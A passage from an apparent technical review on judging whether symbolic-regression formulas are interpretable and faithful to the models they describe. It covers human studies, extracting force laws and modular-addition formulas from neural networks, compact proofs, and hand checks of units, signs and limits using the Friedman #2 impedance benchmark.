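| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

Participants did not do significantly better than guessing on the "what if" question for the neural network after the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests. For the logistic regression, more than a third got the original calculation wrong, even with a step-by-step worksheet.

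Slack and colleagues argue that a model should be called locally interpretable, meaning understandable for a given input and small changes to it, only if people can do these tasks with it. A defence lawyer, for example, may need to check that a client's risk score is correct and argue about how it would change if one fact were different. Given the error rates, an expert whose hand calculation disagrees with the computer's output should first look for a slip in the calculation. Experts may make fewer slips than these participants did, but the experiment can't show how many fewer.

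Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each model performed. For a decision tree, the count depends on the path an input takes, and in their example one input requires 17 operations and another 32. Participants took longer when a model performed more operations, and some spent over 30 minutes on a neural network. Accuracy clearly fell with more operations for decision trees, but there was no clear trend for the other two models. The researchers suggest that the range of operation counts may have been too narrow, or that some participants didn't understand the task.

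They also cite earlier experiments by Lage and colleagues, in which 900 people worked with sets of logical rules. More complex rules slowed people down but had no significant link with accuracy. The evidence that longer calculations take more time is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cause more mistakes. Participants consistently failed on the largest neural networks, which had more than 100 operations. But none of the other models had a similar number, so either the length of the calculation or the type of model could explain the failures.

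Experiments with people are hard to run on a large scale, so some researchers use language models as substitute readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these models can predict a system's output correctly without using the explanation they receive. Their success is therefore poor evidence that the explanation would help a person.

### Choosing the more readable formula

Another approach is to ask people which of two formulas they find more interpretable. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, used such choices to tailor a genetic programming search to each user. As the search runs, the user repeatedly chooses between two candidate formulas, and a neural network learns to predict these choices from six features, including size, the number of constants and the nesting of non-arithmetic functions.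 The search then looks for formulas that are accurate and that the network scores as interpretable.

Virgolin and colleagues tried this with 61 engineering students, using data on Boston house prices and German credit applications. They ranked about 9,000 formulas using each student's network and compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the average difference between random orderings. The rankings for two students differed by 0.13 on average. The ranking for a student differed on average by about 0.20 from the ranking by the 2020 survey's score, and by about 0.25 from a ranking by size. Most students therefore seemed to have a similar idea of readability, which size matched only roughly, though some pairs of students disagreed much more than average.

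The experiment's design may explain some of this agreement. Every network first learned from the survey's score, and all used the same six features. The interface also showed each formula's size below it, which may have influenced the students' choices.

At the end, the students compared formulas from their own searches with similarly accurate ones from searches that used the survey's score or size. They didn't know which were which. For simple formulas, the search method made little difference. For more complex ones, students generally preferred the formulas from their own searches by about 10 to 20%, except on the credit data, where they preferred those from the size-based search by about 7%.

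Nadizar, Rovito and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of the Ingredients for Learning Interpretable Symbolic Regression Models*, tested a more general version of the system with 42 students. The students tended to prefer the formulas from the non-personalised searches, which the researchers call a negative result. They made barely 50 choices per run, compared with about 100 in the earlier experiment. In tests with simulated users, the new networks typically couldn't rank formulas well with so few choices. The minority of students who gave more feedback tended to prefer the personalised formulas. So there is some evidence that readers differ in what they find readable, but much less that a search can learn one person's preferences in ten minutes.

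In *Beyond Formula Complexity*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 108 experts to judge 172 pairs of formulas with similar accuracy and complexity, and tested whether the experts preferred the formula less sensitive to rounding. They measured this sensitivity by the number of significant digits lost during a calculation. For example, suppose someone calculates (x + 1000) − 1000 for x = 1.234 and rounds each step to four significant digits. The sum becomes 1001, and subtracting 1000 leaves 1, so the last three digits of x are lost.

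The experts' preferences agreed with this measure 70.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The formulas in each pair were about equally complex, which suggests that experts respond to structure as well as length. They may not have been thinking about rounding, since deep nesting can make a formula both sensitive to rounding and unpleasant to read. Yu and colleagues' example of a hard formula contains the nested expression sin(sin(cot(x))).

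Preferring a formula is also different from understanding it. One of the simplest formulas from the searches by Virgolin and colleagues was

(x₁₂ / −2.75) × −0.25

which is just x₁₂ divided by 11. A student could reasonably choose this over a longer formula without noticing that.

### Rules based on familiar ideas

A rule can be simple to compute and still be hard for people to predict. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each participant saw how one algorithm had ranked a feed of political posts, then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher.

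People best predicted what an algorithm would do when they were familiar with the idea behind it, could think of that idea as a single concept, and applied it in the same way as the algorithm did. If any of these conditions failed, accuracy was close to chance. Some algorithms that used large language models were predictable, while some that only counted words were not.

Participants never saw the rules, so the experiment didn't test how well people read formulas. But it suggests that a reader's knowledge of the subject could matter. A doctor who sees weight divided by height squared may recognise it as body mass index, a single familiar quantity, while someone else sees a division and a power. The same formula could therefore be effectively shorter for the doctor.

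### Formulas without a subject

Most experiments on formulas couldn't test how well domain experts work out what a formula does, because their designers removed the subject matter. Icke and Rosenberg used generic expressions so that their results wouldn't depend on any particular field. Slack and colleagues invented their data to keep participants' domain knowledge from affecting the results. Virgolin and colleagues didn't tell the students in their study what the variables meant, because the students weren't experts in housing or credit. The researchers consider the lack of domain experts the study's main limitation. Yu and colleagues did recruit experts, but asked about their preferences rather than having them work out what the formulas do.

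Newton's law of cooling illustrates what these designs leave out. Without its usual names, it becomes

x₁ + (x₂ − x₁)e^(−x₃x₄)

A survey respondent could calculate the formula's output and work out that it approaches x₁ as x₄ increases, provided x₃ is positive. But only someone who knows that x₁ is the temperature of the room can tell that this is what a cooling object should do. If the first x₁ were x₂ instead, the formula would be just as easy to calculate, but it would wrongly predict that the object ends up at its starting temperature.

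There is little evidence about how people read formulas whose subject they know, apart from the apartment-price experiments and the specialist's trust ratings in the 2022 competition. Familiarity might help experts notice a mistake like the one above, or it might lead them to assume that a familiar-looking formula is right without working through it. No formula in Icke and Rosenberg, the 2020 survey, or Slack and colleagues contained a deliberate mistake for readers to find.

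## Establishing whether the formula is the model or a stand-in for one

Before checking a formula, an expert needs to know whether it is the model or a stand-in for one. Schnur and Chawla's body-fat formula makes the predictions itself, so an expert who reads it is reading the model. But some researchers train a neural network, then fit a formula to it. If the network still makes the predictions, the formula is a stand-in, and an expert who checks it learns about the network only to the extent that the two agree.

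*VERaiPHY* (Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can reproduce data perfectly while encoding a physical constant only implicitly. This gives physicists a reason to want a formula, because a result is useful for fundamental physics only if they can state and test it. When researchers discard the network and use the formula in its place, as some do, the formula is the model and the network was just a way of finding it.

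### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a formula matches the model it stands for. A checker can measure it by running the formula and the network on the same inputs and calculating R² against the network's outputs instead of the observed data. If the network wrongly predicts that a cooling object will end up colder than the room, a faithful formula must predict the same.

A high R² can hide serious disagreements between the formula and the network. Suppose a checker tries 1,000 inputs, and the network's outputs have a variance of 1. If the formula is off by 0.1 on every input, the squared errors add up to 10 and R² is 0.99. R² is also 0.99 if the formula matches exactly on 990 inputs and is off by 1 on the other ten. Those ten might be the only patients in the data with kidney failure, and for them the formula would be a poor guide to the network. A checker should also ask for the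 largest disagreement and for the fidelity within each group that matters. All these measures cover only the kinds of input that someone tried.

### Force laws inside a graph network

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues fitted formulas to parts of a network instead of its final outputs. They simulated particles moving under known forces, then trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. One small neural network inside it takes a pair of particles and produces a list of numbers called a message. The graph network adds up the messages for each particle, and another small neural network converts the total into an acceleration. Similarly, a physicist calculates acceleration by adding up the forces on a particle and dividing by its mass.

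The messages could therefore correspond to forces, but the training only rewarded correct accelerations. When each message had 100 numbers, the most variable numbers had almost no linear relationship with the true forces (R² of 0.036 or less). When Cranmer and colleagues limited messages to two or three numbers, to match the dimensions of the simulated space, R² was at least 0.947. They also kept 100 numbers but penalised large ones, which pushed most towards zero. With this penalty, R² was at least 0.977 for springs and gravity-like forces but 0.004 or less for electric charges.

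They then ran symbolic regression on the messages. For an inverse-square force in three dimensions, one number in the message was approximately

(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) × m₂ / r³

Here Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along two axes, r is the total distance and m₂ is the mass of the other particle. The formula is consistent with the usual m₁m₂/r², though it looks quite different. Δx and Δy grow in proportion to r, so dividing them by r³ gives a force that falls as 1/r². The message mixes two directions because the network can rotate its axes without changing its predictions. The particle's own mass, m₁, is missing because it cancels when the force becomes an acceleration. An expert who didn't allow for these differences could reject a correct formula.

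The search recovered the force law in all eight test systems when messages were short, in six with the penalty, and in none with unrestricted messages. The networks' accuracy differed little. For springs in two dimensions, the unrestricted network predicted the motion with a test error of 0.047 and the penalised one with 0.045. Finding the spring law in the penalised network is therefore no evidence that the unrestricted one computes forces in the same way.

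Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known formula. Using a simulation of the universe, they predicted how much denser than average the matter is around a clump of dark matter, called a halo, from the haloes nearby. To test extrapolation, they hid the densest 20% of haloes during training. These were the average errors:

| Model | Haloes used for training | Hidden haloes |
|---|---|---|
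| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula predicted the hidden haloes much better than the network did, so it described the network poorly there. Their errors imply that the two differed by at least 0.053 on average. An auditor who used the formula to estimate the network's error on those haloes would get a figure 37% too low. Cranmer and colleagues had also refitted the formula's constants to the simulation data, so only its structure came from the network. It makes more sense to judge this formula as a model in its own right than as a stand-in for the network.

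### Force laws from a transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for a force law in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They simulated planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws and trained the transformer on 10 million sequences of positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

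To test whether the transformer had learned Newtonian mechanics, they trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. They then used PySR to fit a formula to these force predictions, with the two masses and the distance as inputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². For five random samples of solar systems, PySR returned these formulas instead:

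| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

A physicist can reject all five quickly. The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 don't contain the distance. Their values also stay between 0.54 and 1, whereas Newton's force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. In sample 4, the force repeatedly changes sign as the distance grows, so gravity would alternate between pulling and pushing. In sample 1, the force oscillates faster and faster as r approaches 0.24.

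The physicist can conclude that these formulas are not Newton's law, but the search could have missed the law even if the transformer's predictions followed it. Vafa and colleagues tested this by applying the same procedure to a simple prediction method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities. PySR recovered Newton's law for all five samples. The law also needs only about 10 nodes, well within the limit of 20. This is good evidence that the transformer's force predictions don't follow Newton's law.

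Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weaker evidence for that. The control shows that PySR can find a short law when the predictions follow one, but PySR also returns a formula when they don't. It could return a different poor approximation for each sample, as it returned a series of odd cosines for the aluminium curve. The list of formulas has no R² values, so a reader can't tell how closely each one fits the predictions.

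The formulas also describe force predictions made after extra training, so they don't show how the transformer predicts orbits. Orbits can be predicted well without a law of force, as Kepler did from geometric patterns. Vafa and colleagues have other evidence that the transformer lacks a Newtonian model. They trained copies of it on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, and found that the copies often gave similar predictions for very different situations and different predictions for similar ones.

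In another version of the experiment, with two bodies of similar mass, PySR returned a force proportional to m₁/e^r. This formula omits the other mass, and its force falls much too quickly at large distances. It is still more plausible at first sight, because the force rises with one mass and falls with distance.

### A trigonometric formula for addition

Matching a network's outputs doesn't show how it computes them. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tested whether a formula also described a network's internal calculations. They trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 is 120, so the answer is 7. The network gives a score to every possible answer c from 0 to 112 and picks the highest. For inputs a and b, Nanda and colleagues found that the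 scores were close to

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and each αₖ is a fitted constant. At the correct answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. A single cosine would leave near-ties. With k = 14, an answer that is too high or low by 8 scores 0.998. Adding the other four cosines separates the answers. If all five have a weight of 1, the correct answer scores 5 and one that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

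The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores, but other calculations might produce similar scores, so Nanda and colleagues examined the weights. The network first converts a and b into lists of numbers, which consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, including the five in the formula. The weights that convert the neurons' activity into scores also contained the five frequencies and almost nothing else. Between these two steps, the neurons' activity contained the sines and cosines of a + b that the formula requires, with 93 to 98% of the variance explained.

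They then changed parts of the network to see whether it really depended on these waves:

- Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly increased the network's loss, the measure of error used in training.
- Removing nearly everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.
- Removing the sines and cosines at these frequencies from the neurons' activity made the network worse than one that gives every answer the same score.
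- Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple trigonometric expressions raised the loss by only 3% and didn't affect accuracy.

These interventions are much stronger evidence than the fit alone, because they show that the network needs the parts in the formula and can do without most of the rest. But a formula can do the task well without describing the network accurately. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the formula did the task slightly better than the network. To measure fidelity, a checker should compare the formula's scores with the network's rather than with the correct answers, because leaving out the network's flaws improves the match with the correct answers.

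Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, point out that Nanda and colleagues described what enters and leaves the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues studied similar transformers that add numbers modulo 59 and found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is proportional to the cosine in the formula.

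These transformers follow a slightly different formula, called the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm above. Each cosine is multiplied by an extra factor, |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|, which can be close to zero. For k = 12 and a − b = 27, it is about 0.03, so that frequency contributes almost nothing to the score. Yip and colleagues found that weaker waves at twice each main frequency compensate for this. A formula containing only the main frequencies would omit these waves, which matter most for particular pairs of inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that a network can also contain several algorithms in parallel, so a formula that accurately describes one part may still be incomplete.

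### Proofs that limit how wrong a network can be

A proof can cover every possible input, including untested ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. By studying the networks' parameters, they found that the networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copy the number with the most weight.

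They used this explanation to write programs that calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. The bound provably never exceeds the true accuracy. The explanation lets the programs avoid testing every input, and they use the worst case for anything it leaves out. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is lower but still valid.

| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Approximate number of operations |
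|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use part of the explanation | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

Using part of the explanation reduced the work by a factor of about 4 million and still gave a useful guarantee. The networks' true accuracy was 99.92%, but the lowest bound was only about 70% because the explanation wasn't complete enough to prove more with so little calculation. Small unexplained errors are a particular problem, because a program that uses the worst case at every step can produce a bound near zero even when the errors mostly cancel in practice.

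A proof of this kind establishes how well the network performs, whether or not anyone finds the explanation sensible. An expert reading a formula judges whether it makes sense, and a formula can make sense without being faithful to the network. However, the proof requires an exact definition of the correct answer for every input. That definition is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers, but not for predicting how a patient will respond to a drug.

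Compact proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they can assess any explanation of a network's mechanism, however it was found. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied them to networks that combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Other researchers had published two conflicting explanations of these networks, and neither led to a useful bound. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed and built an idealised network from their own explanation. For each input, they calculated the correct answer's lead in the idealised network and an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ. If the lead was larger than that limit, the real network had to be right.

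For rearrangements of five objects, this guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and took a third as long as testing every input. The explanation is therefore well supported for those networks but much less so for the others.

The method is still difficult to apply to large models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the main obstacle as writing the proofs, which researchers have so far done by hand. It explores using a crosscoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into simpler features. But the crosscoder is also a stand-in, and it was less faithful to the model in the deeper layers.

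### Networks designed to become formulas

Another way to narrow the gap is to design networks that are easier to convert into formulas. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are based on a theorem that any continuous function of several variables, over a bounded range, is a combination of additions and functions of one variable. Multiplication, for example, needs only sums, differences and squares:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

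In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection has its own learned curve, and the nodes only add up their inputs. A reader can plot each curve and look for a standard function that resembles it, as *Inferring hidden forcing in a biological oscillator using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) describes.

*CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies this to catastrophe bonds, whose investors can lose money if a disaster happens. It removes weak connections, refines the remaining curves, and replaces them with functions from a chosen list. It calls the result a "surrogate", which is accurate because the chosen functions only approximate the learned curves.

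The approximation can be good enough to identify the right type of function. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) tested six systems with known formulas and identified the right type, such as exponential or cosine, for each. The chosen functions fitted the curves with an R² between 0.905 and 0.989.

However, these values measure the fit to individual curves, and a small error in one curve can grow as it passes through the next. Suppose a curve's values are spread evenly between 0 and 5, and the function that replaces it is always off by 0.1. The fit has an R² of about 0.995, but if the next curve is an exponential, its output will be off by about 10%. A checker therefore needs to know how closely the whole formula matches the model, as well as how closely each function matches its curve.

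*In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) finds this weakness in the standard method, which chooses a function for each curve in isolation. The choice can also depend on training's random starting values, so repeating the process may produce a different formula. Choosing the functions in the context of the whole network reduced the median test error by up to 99.8%.

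*Symbolic-KAN* (2026) builds standard functions into the network itself, so nobody has to fit them to learned curves afterwards. If people use the formula exactly as trained, the formula is the model. If someone then rounds its constants or drops small terms for readability, the checker has to measure again how closely it matches the trained network.

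## Checking the algebra, constants, units, signs and limits

An expert who knows what a formula represents can test much of it with a pencil and a calculator. The simplest checks need only mathematics, while others need knowledge of the subject. These checks use no new data, so they can't confirm a formula on their own, but they can sometimes rule one out within a minute.

### Algebra

Two formulas can look different and still be the same. In the 2022 competition, Bingo returned 0.4(x₁ + 6.25)(x₂ − 3.75) + 10.37 for data generated by 0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1. Multiplying out the brackets gives

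(x₁ + 6.25)(x₂ − 3.75) = x₁x₂ − 3.75x₁ + 6.25x₂ − 23.4375

Multiplying this by 0.4 and adding 10.37 gives

0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 0.995

De Franca and colleagues call the match exact. The last constant would be exactly 1 if Bingo's 10.37 were a shortened 10.375.

Rounding can cause much larger differences. For a harder task, the generating formula was

(0.4x₁x₂ − 1.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ + 1) / (0.2(x₁² + x₂²) + 1)

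A program called Operon returned a formula with this numerator:

−1.66x₁ + (−0.02x₁ − 0.15)(−16.15x₂ − 6.46)

The formula multiplies out to 0.323x₁x₂ − 1.531x₁ + 2.423x₂ + 0.969. The coefficient of x₁x₂ is 19% too low, but rounding may explain the discrepancy. If 0.02 and 0.15 were rounded from 0.0248 and 0.1548, all four coefficients agree with the generating formula to within about 0.1%.

Operon's denominator contains 0.19 and 0.21 where the true one has 0.2 twice. If D stands for 0.2x₁² + 1, Operon's denominator simplifies to

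√((D + 0.19x₂²)(D + 0.21x₂²))

This never differs from the true denominator, D + 0.2x₂², by more than 0.13%. The competition's automatic test still counted no exact recoveries at this level of difficulty, because the only differences it allowed from the true formula were a constant offset or a constant factor. An expert should therefore ask for the unrounded constants before rejecting a formula on its algebra.

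If two formulas agree after allowing for rounding, the expert has shown that they are the same expression. Otherwise they are different formulas, though their predictions may be similar. A match is conclusive in a benchmark, where someone knows the generating formula. Elsewhere, algebra mainly helps to remove clutter, such as terms that cancel, before the other checks.

### Constants

A fitted constant sometimes turns out to be a familiar number. Desmond ran an exhaustive search on 100,000 noise-free data points and found

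y = 0.3989 × 0.6065^(x²)

The number 0.6065 is close to 1/√e, and 0.3989 is close to 1/√(2π). With those exact values, the formula becomes

y = (1/√(2π)) × e^(−x²/2)

This is the standard normal density, or bell curve. Substituting the exact constants reduced the mean squared error to 3 × 10⁻³³, which is zero to within the computer's precision. The search hadn't reached this error because its numerical optimiser stopped slightly short of the best values.

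The expert can also check that the area under the curve is 1, as it must be for a probability density. The area under a curve of the form a × b^(x²) is a√(π/ln(1/b)), which is 0.9998 for the fitted constants. An expert who recognised only one of the two constants could have used this rule to work out the other.

Matches can also happen by chance. If a computer tries 10,000 expressions whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which takes very little time, on average one will agree with any given number in that range to four decimal places. *Discovering the Underlying Analytic Structure Within Standard Model Constants Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) automates the search for expressions that produce the value of a physical constant from integers, functions and other physical constants. When there is only one number to reproduce, the fit alone can't distinguish a meaningful expression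 from a coincidence. Desmond's case is much stronger because two simple constants matched, they belong together in a well-known formula, and that formula fits 100,000 points.

With noisy data, the error won't fall to zero even if the expert has recognised the constants correctly. Fully optimised constants give the lowest possible error on the data used for fitting, so replacing them with exact values will usually raise it slightly. The expert should instead check whether the exact values lie within the uncertainty of the fitted ones. Failing to recognise a constant is not evidence against a formula. The constant in Newton's law of cooling, for example, depends on the object and has no special value.

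### A formula for a circuit

The remaining checks are easier to follow on a single example. In a series circuit, current flows through a resistor, a coil and a capacitor, one after another. With an alternating supply, the ratio of voltage to current is called the impedance, Z, and electrical theory gives

Z = √(R² + (ωL − 1/(ωC))²)

Here R is the resistance in ohms, L is the coil's inductance in henries, C is the capacitance in farads, and ω is 2π times the frequency in hertz. *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines* (Friedman, 1991) used this problem to test a new regression method, and it later became a standard test problem known as Friedman #2.

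Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, fitted the problem with PySR ten times. Every run returned

Z = ωL

This formula has size 3 and an R² of 0.997, but it leaves out both the resistor and the capacitor.

### Units

Quantities can be added only if they have the same units. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a velocity and a time, whose sum is undefined. Multiplying quantities multiplies their units, and the input to a sine, logarithm or exponential must be a pure number.

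In the circuit, ω is measured per second, a henry is an ohm-second and a farad is a second per ohm, so both ωL and 1/(ωC) are in ohms. Squaring them, adding R² and taking the square root also gives ohms, so the full formula passes the units check. But ωL alone would also pass, so checking units doesn't show that it leaves out two of the three components.

A failed unit check means that something is wrong, but it may only be a misprint. Taskin, Xie and Lazebnik (2025), in *Knowledge Integration for Physics-informed Symbolic Regression Using Pre-trained Large Language Models*, print this formula for a weight on a spring:

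x(t) = A cos((k/m)t + φ)

The spring constant k is in kilograms per second squared and the mass m is in kilograms, so (k/m)t has units of 1/second instead of being a pure number. The correct expression is √(k/m) × t, which appears later in the same paper.

A formula with a wrong numerical factor can also pass a units check. An object falling from height h reaches a speed of √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula √(gh) has the same units but gives a speed 29% too low.

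The result of a units check also depends on whether fitted constants can have units. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* assumes that constants are pure numbers, while *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (2026) lets users give them units. The body-fat formula contains 2.24 − 0.0131 × waist. If 0.0131 is a pure number, this expression subtracts centimetres from a pure number and fails the check, but it passes if 0.0131 is "per centimetre". If constants can have any units, almost any polynomial passes, because each coefficient can supply whatever units its term lacks. The expert then has to ask whether the units of each constant make sense.

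The units of the variables may be uncertain. If a dataset doesn't specify them, *InsightSR* (2026) has a language model infer them from the problem description, then enforces the inferred units throughout the search. An expert should check these units against the original record of the measurements.

Some software rules are also too strict for hand checks. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) allows non-integer powers only of pure numbers. The rule is harmless in the paper's own program, which first rescales every variable to a pure number. But an engineer who applied it to quantities in ohms would wrongly reject the square root in the impedance formula.

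### Signs

An expert often knows whether a quantity should rise or fall when one variable increases and the others stay fixed. They can check whether the formula agrees by differentiating it with respect to that variable and looking at the sign of the derivative across the range of interest.

The derivative of the full impedance formula with respect to resistance is R/Z, which is positive whenever R is, so adding resistance always raises the impedance. The derivative of the short formula, ωL, with respect to R is zero. The short formula therefore predicts that replacing a 1-ohm resistor with a 100-ohm one would not change the impedance, which an engineer can immediately reject.

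Inductance is more complicated. The derivative with respect to L is

ω(ωL − 1/(ωC)) / Z

The derivative of the impedance with respect to L is negative when ωL is smaller than 1/(ωC) and positive when it is larger. In the short formula, more inductance always raises the impedance, which is correct only for circuits where ωL is larger than 1/(ωC).

If a slope has the wrong sign at some inputs, the formula is wrong there, provided the expert's expectation applies to those inputs and assumes the same variables are held fixed. Correct signs are weaker evidence because many formulas share them. For example, x, x³ and e^x all rise with x. A correct sign also doesn't show that changing the variable would have the effect the slope describes.

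### Limits and singularities

At extreme inputs, a complicated formula often reduces to something the expert already knows. Suppose L shrinks to zero while R stays at 100 ohms and ω stays at 500. The short formula gives an impedance of zero. An engineer would object that removing the coil leaves the 100-ohm resistor in the circuit, so the impedance can't fall below 100 ohms.

Limits can also expose damage from simplifying a formula. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, searched for the equation of a simulated oscillator. When the oscillator is at position x with zero velocity, its true acceleration is

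0.8 sin(x) − 0.2x³ − x cos(x)

Near x = 0, sin(x) is approximately x and cos(x) is approximately 1, so the acceleration is about −0.2x. The search found a formula that, at zero velocity, is almost exactly

−0.0954 sin(x) + 0.0810x³ − 0.0203x⁵ − 0.0523 sin(2x)

Near zero, sin(2x) is about 2x, so the acceleration is about −0.0954x − 0.1046x, which is again −0.2x. The formula passes this check, although it looks quite different from the true one.

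Xiao and colleagues then removed several terms as negligible, including the last two, which left −0.0954 sin(x) + 0.0810x³. They say that the simplified equation reproduces the main dynamics and that its coefficients "differ slightly" from the true ones. But one of the removed terms, with coefficient 0.0523, had provided more than half of the pull at small displacements. Without it, the acceleration near zero is only −0.0954x, less than half the correct value, so small oscillations would take about 45% longer. Beyond x = 1, the simplified formula pushes the oscillator away from the centre.

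A singularity is an input at which a formula becomes infinite or undefined. To find singularities, an expert looks for denominators that can reach zero, logarithms of zero or negative numbers, and square roots of negative numbers. For example, the size-8 formula for aluminium, 71.2 cos(x/(x − 0.277)), oscillates faster and faster as the strain x approaches 0.277, which does not match any behaviour of the metal.

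Some singularities belong in a formula. As ω approaches zero, ωL falls to zero and 1/(ωC) grows without limit, so the full impedance formula becomes infinite. This is correct because a capacitor blocks a steady current.

A formula that fails in a limit may still work well enough away from that limit. Checking the limits also doesn't test the formula between them. For example, √(R² + (ωL)²) and R + ωL both give R when L is zero and ωL when R is zero. But when R and ωL are both 100, the first gives about 141 and the second gives 200.

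### Magnitudes

To check magnitudes, an expert puts in realistic numbers and asks whether each term has a sensible size. At R = 100, ω = 500 and L = 0.05, ωL is 25. In the benchmark's version of the full formula, the impedance is √(100² + 25²), or about 103. An engineer should be suspicious that this value doesn't depend on the capacitance.

The explanation is a missing factor of a million. In the original problem, C ranges from 1 to 11 microfarads, or millionths of a farad. Scikit-learn's *make_friedman2* also draws C from 1 to 11, but puts the number into the formula without converting it to farads. The R version, mlbench's *Benchmark Problem Friedman 2*, does the same.

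In the code, 1/(ωC) is therefore never more than 0.008 ohms. With C in microfarads, it would be between about 52 and 7,960 ohms. As a result, the capacitor has almost no effect in the benchmark. A dimensional check can't detect the mistake, because farads and microfarads measure the same kind of quantity.

These are the impedances in ohms for R = 100, ω = 500 and C = 5, where C is in microfarads for the real circuit:

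| Inductance L | Short formula, ωL | Benchmark code | Real circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 412 |
| 0.05 | 25 | 103 | 388 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 412 | 100 |
| 1 | 500 | 510 | 141 |

In the real circuit, the impedance falls as L rises from 0 to 0.8. At 0.8, ωL and 1/(ωC) are both 400 and cancel out, a condition called resonance. At the frequencies the benchmark covers, its resonance occurs only when L is almost zero.

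The missing factor also explains how ωL could reach an R² of 0.997. In the benchmark, ωL can be as high as 1,759 ohms, while R never exceeds 100. R is larger than ωL in only about 8% of cases. The short formula is at least 29% too low in those cases, but the errors are small compared with the overall variation in impedance.

An engineer who rejected the formula ωL because it omits the capacitor would be right about circuits in general but wrong about the benchmark, where the capacitor hardly matters. Objecting that it omits the resistor would be right in both cases. So when a formula conflicts with what an expert knows, the expert should also check how the data were generated.

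### Help from software

Checking the sign of a derivative at every possible input is tedious, and software can help. Suppose an expert wants to know whether this formula always rises for x between 0 and 1:

f(x) = x³/3 − x²/2 + x/2

The formula's slope is x² − x + 0.5, which is never below 0.25. Because x appears twice, interval arithmetic for x from 0 to 1 gives too wide a range, −0.5 to 1.5, and can't rule out a negative slope. If the program splits the range of x into quarters and repeats the calculation, the lower bounds are 0.25, 0.0625, 0 and 0.0625, which proves that the slope is never negative for x from 0 to 1.

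A pass from interval arithmetic is a proof for the whole range, but a failure may be a false alarm. When testing individual points, one bad point proves that the formula fails, but even thousands of good ones can miss a problem between them.

*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) builds this check into the search. The user specifies known properties of the formula's shape, such as that the output must rise with a certain variable or stay within certain limits, and the program uses interval arithmetic to bound each candidate and its derivatives. On 19 synthetic and four real problems, two algorithms of this kind found models that met the constraints, while an unmodified search did not. A related method that fits polynomials predicted the test data best, but its models were much larger.

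The choice of constraint matters. Requiring the impedance to be at least R would exclude ωL, but requiring only that it never fall as R rises would not, because ωL doesn't change with R.

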